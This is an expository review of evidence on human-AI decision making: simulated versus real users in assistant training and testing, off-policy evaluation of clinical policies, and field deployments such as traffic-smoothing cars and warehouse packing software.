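The best evidence that people often make a good AI system's decisions worse is a review of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and better than people alone when people were better than the AI.

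The exercise experiments fit this pattern. Participants who always received suggestions were right 65–69% of the time, while one group scored 59% without help and the AI scored 71–73%. On average, an organisation that could let the AI decide would have lost accuracy by involving people. But if the law or the stakes require a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the unaided person, and the suggestions helped.

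In the complex sepsis cases, by contrast, physicians did far better than they would have by always following the AI. But the researchers chose cases in which the AI was known to be weak, so the result does not show that physicians should override it in ordinary cases, where its advice was better than the original doctors' decisions.

Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, but doctors may be most valuable for preventing rare disasters. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors stopped about 0.7 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. If only one recommendation in twenty were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 6.6 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Their oversight would then help only if an unsafe dose did more than 6.6 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

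## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

Developers often train and test conversational assistants with a language model playing the user. The assistant is a policy whose actions are its messages, and what happens next depends on the user's reply. Reinforcement learning needs many replies to new messages, which a log of old conversations cannot supply. Paying people to write these replies is expensive, and a half-trained assistant might give those people harmful answers. Developers have therefore added simulated users to training that previously involved no person, as others did with cloned partners in Overcooked and simulated pilots for aircraft warnings.

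In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as part of the environment, as Carroll and colleagues did with their human model in Overcooked. They argue that a language model told to act as a user is nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Training with such a simulator therefore exposes an assistant to little of the randomness it will face with real users.

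### How much simulators inflate success

τ-bench is a test for customer-service agents. The agent helps a customer with a flight or a purchase, and a program then checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that role to 451 people, who produced three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 in the main comparison.

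The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The same frozen agent's success rate therefore dropped by as much as 14.2 percentage points from simulators to people. The agent succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with four simulators fine-tuned to act like users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. The agent's regret is unknown because no other agent was tested with people.

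The general-purpose simulators were too helpful. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the human customer gave a few words at a time and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. An agent that talks only to simulated customers like this gets little practice at asking for missing information.

To score how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues compare the rates of various behaviours. If a behaviour has rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

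$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For GPT-4o, some of the results are:

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

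The User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate at five levels of task difficulty, and the sixth measures agreement with people's ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

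A simulated user with a high index can still give a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds with people. GPT-5.1 had one of the higher indices, at 73.5, but its success rates differed from those with people by an average of 17 percentage points across the difficulty levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an index of 61.9, was off by about 9 points, almost as close as different groups of people were to each other. For predicting only how often an agent will succeed, this difference in success rates is more useful than the index, which averages it with other measures.

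Zhou and colleagues also instructed a simulator, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like a person by revealing information gradually, pushing back and showing frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human rate, but it became too uncertain and its average error in the success rate rose from 18 to 29 points.

The human figure of 63.6% has its own biases. Participants played customers from written instructions and may have confused details that a real customer would know, which would make the agent look worse than it is. But the researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. When they checked this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the filter tended to remove difficult customers, as the exclusions in the first Overcooked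 study may have done, the remaining customers were easier to serve than real ones.

### Simulated feedback

After each conversation, participants rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher than the participants' on a scale from 0 to 2. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower than participants did. A developer who trained on GPT-5.1's ratings would have little reason to fix an agent that people find robotic.

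The automatic check of the database disagreed with people too. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and judged that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Some of that 33% were probably correct refusals, such as declining a refund that company policy forbids, which the survey recorded as a kind of "no". Participants can also be wrong about whether a booking went through, and earlier audits found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. Neither measure can therefore reliably replace the other, and an agent trained to pass the check could have high regret by its users' standards even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic.

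### Matching the variety of real users

A simulator can match the average rates of real users but lack their variety. Suppose half of all users give every detail at once and the other half give none until asked. A simulator that always gives half the details would match the average but behave like neither group.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of behaviour instead. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A language model extracted each user's goal, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations. Another language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers converted these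 descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The measure is zero if the shares are identical. It rises both when a simulator misses something people do and when the simulator does something people rarely do. To check the clusters, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time.

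Two sets of real users with similar goals were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator to real users on coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a distance of 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, although it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced coding users' requests for alternatives and corrections of errors, but it failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and added too many thanks and greetings.

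Part of this distance may come from the assistants rather than the simulated users. The simulators talked to a 2026 model, while the people in the WildChat data talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Real people might also be friendlier to a better assistant, or need to correct it less. Comparing two sets of real users does not remove this effect, because both sets come from the logs.

Mixing simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the distance from real users on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, closing about 9% of the gap between the better simulator and the real-user baseline. On writing, the same pair closed less than 2%. A mixture can only produce behaviour that at least one of its simulators already shows, and adding a worse simulator can increase the distance. On coding, Gemma 4 31B had a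 distance of 0.297 alone and 0.346 when mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two studies rank some simulators very differently. HumanLM-opinion, a model fine-tuned to simulate people, came last of 31 in Zhou and colleagues' index, but in Mehri and colleagues' comparison it nearly matched the best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came 27th in the index. A simulator's faithfulness probably depends on the task as well as on how researchers measure it, because a simulated customer has to follow a detailed script, while a simulated WildChat user has only a general goal.

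### Whether a better simulator trains a better assistant

Suh and colleagues judged simulators by the assistants trained with them, because a simulator could differ from people in ways that do not matter for training, or resemble them closely but differ in one way that does. They trained copies of the same small language model, with 3 billion parameters, in conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger model instructed to play a user, and another was the same larger model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat. Two language models that knew the user's goal judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

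These are the judges' average scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to different simulated users:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New simulator, fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training an assistant with the role-player raised its score by 20 points when the role-player was also the test user. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, that assistant scored 72.9, so its regret there was at least 9.6. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did no worse with the role-player than one trained with the role-player itself. Similarly, aircraft warnings designed for an unpredictable pilot remained almost as safe with a predictable one. When the fine-tuned simulator was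 the user, the assistant trained with it also outperformed one trained with a partly improved role-player, and its lead grew as conversations went on, as expected from the theory of compounding errors.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better of two assistants' replies. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original in 50.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the 20-point gain in training had produced no measurable benefit for people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

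Training with better simulated users therefore did help real users, but poor simulation does not explain the whole failure. Even in tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player led the original by 12 points, a difference that people did not notice. The tests covered more kinds of task than the human study, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Another likely cause is that the assistants were trained to score well with the judges, and the judges may reward qualities that people care little about.

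Simpler changes to the role-player also helped. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that the assistants had to continue, the trained assistant's win rate against the original rose from 55.4% to 59.9% when the role-player started with a real user's first message, and to 61.3% when it was given a personality. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a win rate of 68.4%, and a larger fine-tuned simulator raised this to 75.0%. Larger role-players brought no significant gain.

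UserLM-8b, made in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' index. That score would be a poor reason to reject the method when training a writing assistant. Suh and colleagues' result also does not show that fine-tuning on WildChat would help a customer-service agent, since it comes from small assistants and measures which of two drafts people preferred rather than whether a task was completed.

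### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used the same cases to compare language models alone, people using those models, and simulated patients using them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Each of 1,298 people in the UK had to decide what care they would need, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

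| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did significantly better than people using the models at naming a relevant condition, and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. Models working alone received the whole written case, but people had to decide what to mention. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers.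 The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which a third were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at choosing between them.

Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The results exclude a more basic software fault that patients could also encounter in ordinary use. The researchers replaced 98 participants because the models had failed to respond in time.

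The simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, succeeded more often than real users, and their results varied too little. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, either all ten or none ended with the right level of care. The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients consulting GPT-4o were 10 percentage points more accurate about the level of care on one scenario than on another, real users were only about 3 points more accurate on average. Simulated patients' accuracy at naming conditions had no relationship with real users' accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a developer who used the simulations to decide which cases needed work could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

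Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of runs on 60 written cases. No people took part, so this is only weak evidence of whether the communication problem remains. More natural wording still shifted the models' errors towards underestimating urgency when the case contained only symptoms.

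Newer studies with people measure somewhat different things. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is the closest in design. It compared AI help with internet searches among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which researchers offered to 5,960 US adults, people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a specially designed agent than after a minimally prompted chatbot. The study did not test whether they could identify their condition.

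The user's knowledge may matter as much as the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the model's suggestions. A simulated patient may have the same advantage, since telling GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge does not remove what it learned in training.

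### The case for simulators

Simulated users are still useful, partly because they cost less. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, for answers to ten scenarios. Testing a revised assistant would require paying new participants, since the original ones have already seen the cases. A simulator can repeat the test overnight after every change, with the same instructions and goals, so it is easier to tell whether the change caused a difference in the results. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then testing with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

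Simulators can also produce behaviour that a human study might miss. If one customer in 500 tries to talk an agent into revealing another customer's details, a study with 495 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such attempt. Developers can instruct a simulator to try it in every conversation and find out whether the agent ever gives way before any real customer's data are at risk. However, the simulator will use only the tactics that its instructions and training suggest, and developers still need records of real users to know how often such attempts occur.

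## Past records and live use

A simulated user will respond to any advice, though perhaps not as a person would. Records of past decisions show what real people did and what followed, but not what would have followed if they had acted differently. Researchers use these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, and a few have then used the policy in practice and compared the results with their estimates.

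### Estimating a return from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from records of decisions that someone else made. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records in which the decision-maker happened to act as the policy would have. If $\mu$ is the recorded decision-makers' policy and $G_i$ is the total reward in record $i$, the estimate from $N$ records of $T$ steps is

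$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

A record with even one action that the policy would never take gets a weight of zero. Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment at each of 10 steps, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time. Only 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of the records match the policy throughout, and each of these gets a weight of about 35. With 1,000 patients, the estimate depends on about 28 of them. If 80% of patients survive, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points with 28 patients, compared with 1.3 with all 1,000. With 20 steps, fewer than one patient in 1,000 matches.

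A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias, and records with zero weight still contribute nothing. Another variant multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so an early reward still counts if the clinician departs from the policy later. This doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, as survival does.

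People's ratings often come at the end too. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues train a network to divide a final rating into a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the rating and similar situations get similar rewards. They tested this on records from four people with Parkinson's disease receiving adaptive brain stimulation and from college students using a tutoring program. Their method estimated ratings more accurately than existing methods did on their own. In some cases the ratings correlated very little with the reward used in training, so a policy with a high estimated return could still disappoint its users.

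Fitted Q-evaluation uses every record. It learns the value of each action under the policy $\pi$ from the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

This is the Q-learning update, except that it uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one. If a patient's doctor departed from the policy on the second day, the patient's record still provides information about the first day. But if doctors rarely gave a treatment in some state, the method extrapolates the treatment's value there from other states.

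Such estimates can rank policies better than they predict their returns. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, checked the method on a simulated moon landing, where they could measure the true returns. Six policies had true returns between −211 and 139, but their fitted estimates were all between 9,225 and 9,248. The estimates put the policies in the right order within each of two groups of three. Across all six, the second-best policy had the highest estimate and the second-worst had the lowest.

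A doubly robust estimate starts with a fitted model's prediction and corrects it using weighted records. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of patients would survive on a certain drug. Doctors gave it to 100 of 1,000 patients, chosen at random, and 75 of them survived, five more than predicted. Each treated patient has a weight of 10, so the correction is 10 × 5/1,000, or 5 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 75%. The estimate is accurate in large samples if either the model or the weights are right. The weights still become extreme over many steps.

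### When sicker patients get different treatment

All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill in a way that doctors can see but do not record. Severely ill patients survive 60% of the time and the others 90%, and a drug does not affect survival in either group. Doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others.

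In the records, 66% of treated patients survive, compared with 84% of untreated patients. A policy that never gives the drug therefore seems to raise survival from 75% to 84%, although it would not change survival at all. A larger database would only make the false gain look more certain. This problem is called hidden confounding. It arises from the physician's private information, which Zhang and Bareinboim showed can also make the physician's intended treatment useful to an automated agent.

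### Estimates for advice that people can reject

$J(\pi)$ is the return when every recommendation takes effect, so even a perfect estimate of it doesn't show what happens when people ignore some recommendations. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example, the estimate would correctly show a gain under full adherence but miss that the advice worsens the results of a doctor who follows it 90% of the time.

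Engineers can evaluate the effective policy instead. If people reject each recommendation independently and then act as they did in the records, the ratio at each step becomes

$$\theta\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} + 1 - \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the adherence level. This estimate is also more precise, because no record gets a weight of zero. In the example with 10 steps and 70% agreement, an adherence level of 50% makes the records as informative as about 36% of their number, compared with 2.8% under full adherence. The difficulty is that records of unaided work do not contain $\theta$, so engineers have to try a range of values or observe people with the aid.

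### The sepsis policy and its critics

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose advice doctors later received in laboratory experiments. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its choices would lead to better survival than the doctors' choices had. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

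Both findings are weak evidence of benefit. A patient treated for three days has 18 dosing decisions. If doctors had matched the policy 70% of the time, only about 28 of the 17,083 patients in its training database would have received the policy's choice of dose every time, even if all of them had stayed that long. The lower mortality could also have appeared even if the doses made no difference, since doctors may depart furthest from typical doses when a patient is dying.

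Rhee (2026) describes some of the criticism in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues listed seven pitfalls in evaluating such policies, including unsuitable estimation methods and too little analysis of confounding. In 2024, Luo and colleagues re-examined sepsis policies and found that random policies scored higher than learned ones with some rewards and evaluation methods.

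In 2024, Choi and colleagues reported an improvement of 10 percentage points for sepsis, and in 2025, Ghasemi and colleagues reported a 32% improvement for coronary artery disease. According to Rhee, neither paper reports a fitted Q-evaluation, and the original AI Clinician paper does not either.

### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Rhee trained policies to choose drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Each patient had two treatment decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six options. The main reward was based on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

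Importance weighting was useless even with only two decisions, because the effective sample was 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients. It was that small mainly because doctors had rarely given one of the treatments. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The learned policies' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted ones, as expected from a method that favours actions whose value it overestimates.

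The standard evaluation showed a small but statistically significant gain over the doctors. A reward that also penalised early deterioration made the gain larger and much more significant. But sicker patients receive different treatments and end up more disabled, so some of the gain might have reflected how sick the patients were. Rhee therefore used a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, then rewarded the policy for the difference between actual and predicted disability.

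| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability relative to prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration relative to prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year relative to prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

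In an exact evaluation, this correction should not change the gap between the policy's return and the doctors' return. Both start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers both returns equally. The change therefore suggests that differences in severity had inflated the fitted model's estimate of the policy's return. The one-year results show this most clearly. At three months, the corrected reward also left out a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which may account for part of the fall.

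A standard test for hidden confounding did not detect the problem. The test calculates how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result, and the gain of 0.0101 passed easily. But severity was recorded, and it affected the estimate through the reward.

Rhee's results do not rule out a benefit from the policy. The correction may have removed up to 27% of a real effect, and the study could not reliably detect a corrected gain below about 0.006. But one point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the largest uncorrected gain was less than a tenth of a point. Doctors at these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little to improve. The study is also a poor test of sequential treatment because 98.3% of the patient features did not change between the two decisions.

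### Choosing a policy's design from records of people

Before training a policy, engineers must decide what it observes and what it is rewarded for. Singh and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to make these choices. They worked with a NASA simulator in which a person simultaneously tracks a target with a joystick, watches gauges and warning lights, keeps fuel tanks at the right level and answers radio instructions. An assistant can take over one task at a time.

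The records came from nine people who had worked with earlier assistants, so they showed how people behave when a machine takes over some of the work. The researchers trained a policy for each candidate set of observations and compared the fitted estimates of return. The best set combined task data, physiological measurements such as heart rate, and estimates of workload. Leaving out the workload estimates reduced the estimated return by only 0.6%, so the researchers chose the simpler set without them. They then chose a reward based on how clearly it separated a trained policy from a random one.

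Nineteen new people tried the result. Each worked with a rule-based assistant in one session, and in another with either the frozen learned policy or a version that kept learning. These are the averages, and lower is better in every row:

| Measure | Rule-based | Learned, frozen | Learned, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Response time to gauges and lights (seconds) | 12.4 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
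| Fuel management failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

The frozen policy was significantly better than the rules at tracking and response time, but significantly worse at managing fuel. Whether it was better overall depends on how much each task matters, and Singh and colleagues do not report the return people achieved under the training reward. Further learning improved radio performance but made people slower to respond to the gauges.

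The experiment also does not show whether the estimates identified the best design, because the researchers tested only the chosen one with people. The estimated returns differed little between designs, since the best was only 2.4% higher than a random policy's.

### Sequences of lessons

Teaching programs were among the first systems in which researchers compared learned policies with ordinary alternatives in live use. The policy chooses the next exercise, and the reward is usually a test score. Students can't veto an exercise, but they can guess, lose interest or leave.

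*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) describes a case from a program that teaches fractions. A model of student learning, fitted to earlier records, predicted that an adaptive sequence would produce much better test scores than a standard one, but real students did no better with the adaptive sequence. The policy had learned to do well with the modelled student, and the researchers had used the same kind of model to evaluate it.

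They propose testing every candidate sequence on several student models, including some not used to design it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adaptive sequence scores 9 with its own model but 5 with two others, while the standard sequence scores 6 with all three. If the other two models also fit the records, the predicted gain depends on one account of how students learn. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer ran the same kind of test with their simulated pilots. Such a test can show that a prediction is fragile, but all the models may share the same mistake.

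Learned sequences have done better overall than this one case suggests. In a 2019 review, *Where's the Reward?*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill found that learned sequences significantly outperformed the alternatives in more than half of the studies that compared them. Learned sequences succeeded most often when researchers had constrained them with theories from psychology and education. Researchers may be less likely to publish failures, so the true success rate could be lower.

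### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

Human drivers often create stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back come to a halt. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2022 test in which researchers put 100 partly automated cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out these waves. In 97 of the cars, a policy trained by reinforcement learning set the speed and following distance of the car's own cruise control.

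The training simulator had a single lane. A lead car replayed a recorded drive on the same motorway, and an automated car and simulated human drivers followed it. The researchers set the simulated drivers' parameters so that small disturbances would grow into waves, as they do in congested traffic. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give the scores that the team used to choose a policy, with 4% of the cars automated. The changes below are relative to traffic with only human drivers. Ranges show the results with two versions of the software that supplied target speeds:

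| Simulated traffic | Fuel used per mile | Cars getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free-flowing | about 0 | +2% | about 0 |

The chosen policy combined one policy for low speeds and another for high speeds. The low-speed policy alone would also have cut fuel use by 25–29% in free-flowing traffic, but it would have done so by slowing everyone down by 28–34%. Nobody could overtake in a single lane, but on a real motorway other drivers would probably have gone round the slow cars. The researchers avoided this by judging candidate policies on throughput and speed as well as fuel. They also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, partly to make the cars acceptable to other drivers.

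*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports fuel savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars in the field. That is close to the prediction for stop-and-go waves, but the prediction covers every car in a simulated line that starts with a recorded wave, while the field result covers cars near the automated ones, in several lanes of changing traffic. The researchers estimated fuel use in the field from each car's movements. The training reward used the same kind of energy model, so an error in those models could skew both figures in the same direction.

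The commercial traffic data used by the policy arrived about three minutes late, and sometimes up to ten. In three minutes, a car at 60 mph covers three miles, most of the four-mile section where cameras recorded the traffic. The software that set the target speeds therefore had to estimate current conditions from old data and from reports by the automated cars.

The test removed most of the uncertainty about the cars' own drivers, because the team hired more than 150 people and trained them to keep to assigned lanes and switch the system on there. Commuters, by contrast, might switch it off when another car cuts in front of them. The other motorists behaved freely, so the test included real reactions to the automated cars.

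*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations in one of the motorway's four lanes during the same experiment, so the test does not show that learning was necessary. In the simulated waves, the best hand-designed controllers saved 12–15% of the fuel, compared with 18–23% for the low-speed learned policy. Testing that difference in the field would require running a fleet with each kind of controller in comparable traffic.

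Another learned policy on the same motorway sets the speed limits shown on electronic signs, which drivers can ignore. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the camera recordings of individual cars to assess whether the signs warned drivers in time. Such recordings can also show how drivers respond to the signs, whereas a simulation has to rely on assumptions about this.

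### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer as a warning about low adherence. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran it to measure the effect of letting merchants override a data-driven tool. The merchants overrode 71.24% of the tool's recommendations, and their power to do so reduced profitability by 5.77%. If the loss came only from the overridden recommendations, and all products were equally profitable, overrides reduced a product's profit by about 8% on average, though many of them may have increased it.

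The experiment shows that, on average, the company would have earned more if it had followed the tool automatically, so the 5.77% is a performance drop caused by people. The tool's regret with merchants who could override it is unknown, because the experiment does not show that the tool gave the best advice for them.

A warehouse experiment comes closer to measuring regret. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied workers at Alibaba, whose software told them which box to use for each order. The workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had better information than the software and found a better solution. In other cases the prescribed arrangement was too difficult or troublesome to carry out. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

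The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The old software's regret on those packages, measured in packing time, was therefore at least 4.5%.

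The theory of partial adherence recommends the same approach, but for decisions that affect later ones, whereas packing one order barely affects the next. The new software did better because some instructions were easier to follow than others, just as doctors accept the modest treatment more often than the radical one. Neither the retail tool nor the packing software was trained by reinforcement learning, so these experiments are evidence about how people treat algorithmic advice and only indirect evidence about learned sequential policies.

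### What a live result can't separate by itself

Suppose a simulator predicts that a maintenance aid will cut a plant's downtime from 10% to 5%, but downtime falls only to 8% after the aid is introduced. The three-point shortfall could come from late recommendations, technicians who rejected good advice, or machines that were older than the simulated ones. If the plant also hired more staff that month, the two-point improvement might not be due to the aid.

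Comparing accepted recommendations with rejected ones does not solve this. Suppose the aid has no effect, and half the machines are easy to maintain and half are difficult. Easy machines break down 5% of the time and difficult ones 25%. Suppose also that technicians accept 90% of the advice about easy machines and 30% of the advice about difficult ones. Machines then break down 10% of the time after accepted advice and 22.5% of the time after rejected advice, so the aid appears to cut breakdowns by more than half.

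The right comparison group depends on the question. If the plant withholds the aid from a random half of its machines, it can compare technicians working with the aid to technicians working alone. To measure how much overrides worsen results, the plant would have to carry out some recommendations automatically, much as the retailer did. To measure regret, it would have to try a second policy with the same technicians.

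Random assignment is harder when one decision affects other people. A car that smooths traffic also helps the drivers behind it, so those drivers cannot serve as the untreated group. Researchers would have to turn the policy on or off for the whole fleet at random each morning, and a week of testing has only five weekday mornings. Weather or a single crash could change the result more than the policy does.

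## How to test a learned decision aid with people

To find out why a maintenance aid underperforms at a plant, researchers can use a simulator that real technicians operate, and change the software and the decision maker independently.

### Crossing the software with the decision maker

The researchers run one frozen policy in six conditions. The software behaves either as it did in training or with the random faults and delays that engineers have measured at the plant. With each kind of software, the recommendations take effect automatically, go to a human model, or go to real technicians. These are invented average scores:

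| Software | Policy alone | Human model | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Realistic randomness and delay | 92 | 78 | 60 |

The policy loses 40 points between training conditions (100) and realistic use (60). Realistic software costs 8 points when the policy acts alone, and people cost 20 points when the software behaves as in training. The other 12 points disappear only when both change, which statisticians call an interaction:

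$$(80 - 60) - (100 - 92) = 12$$

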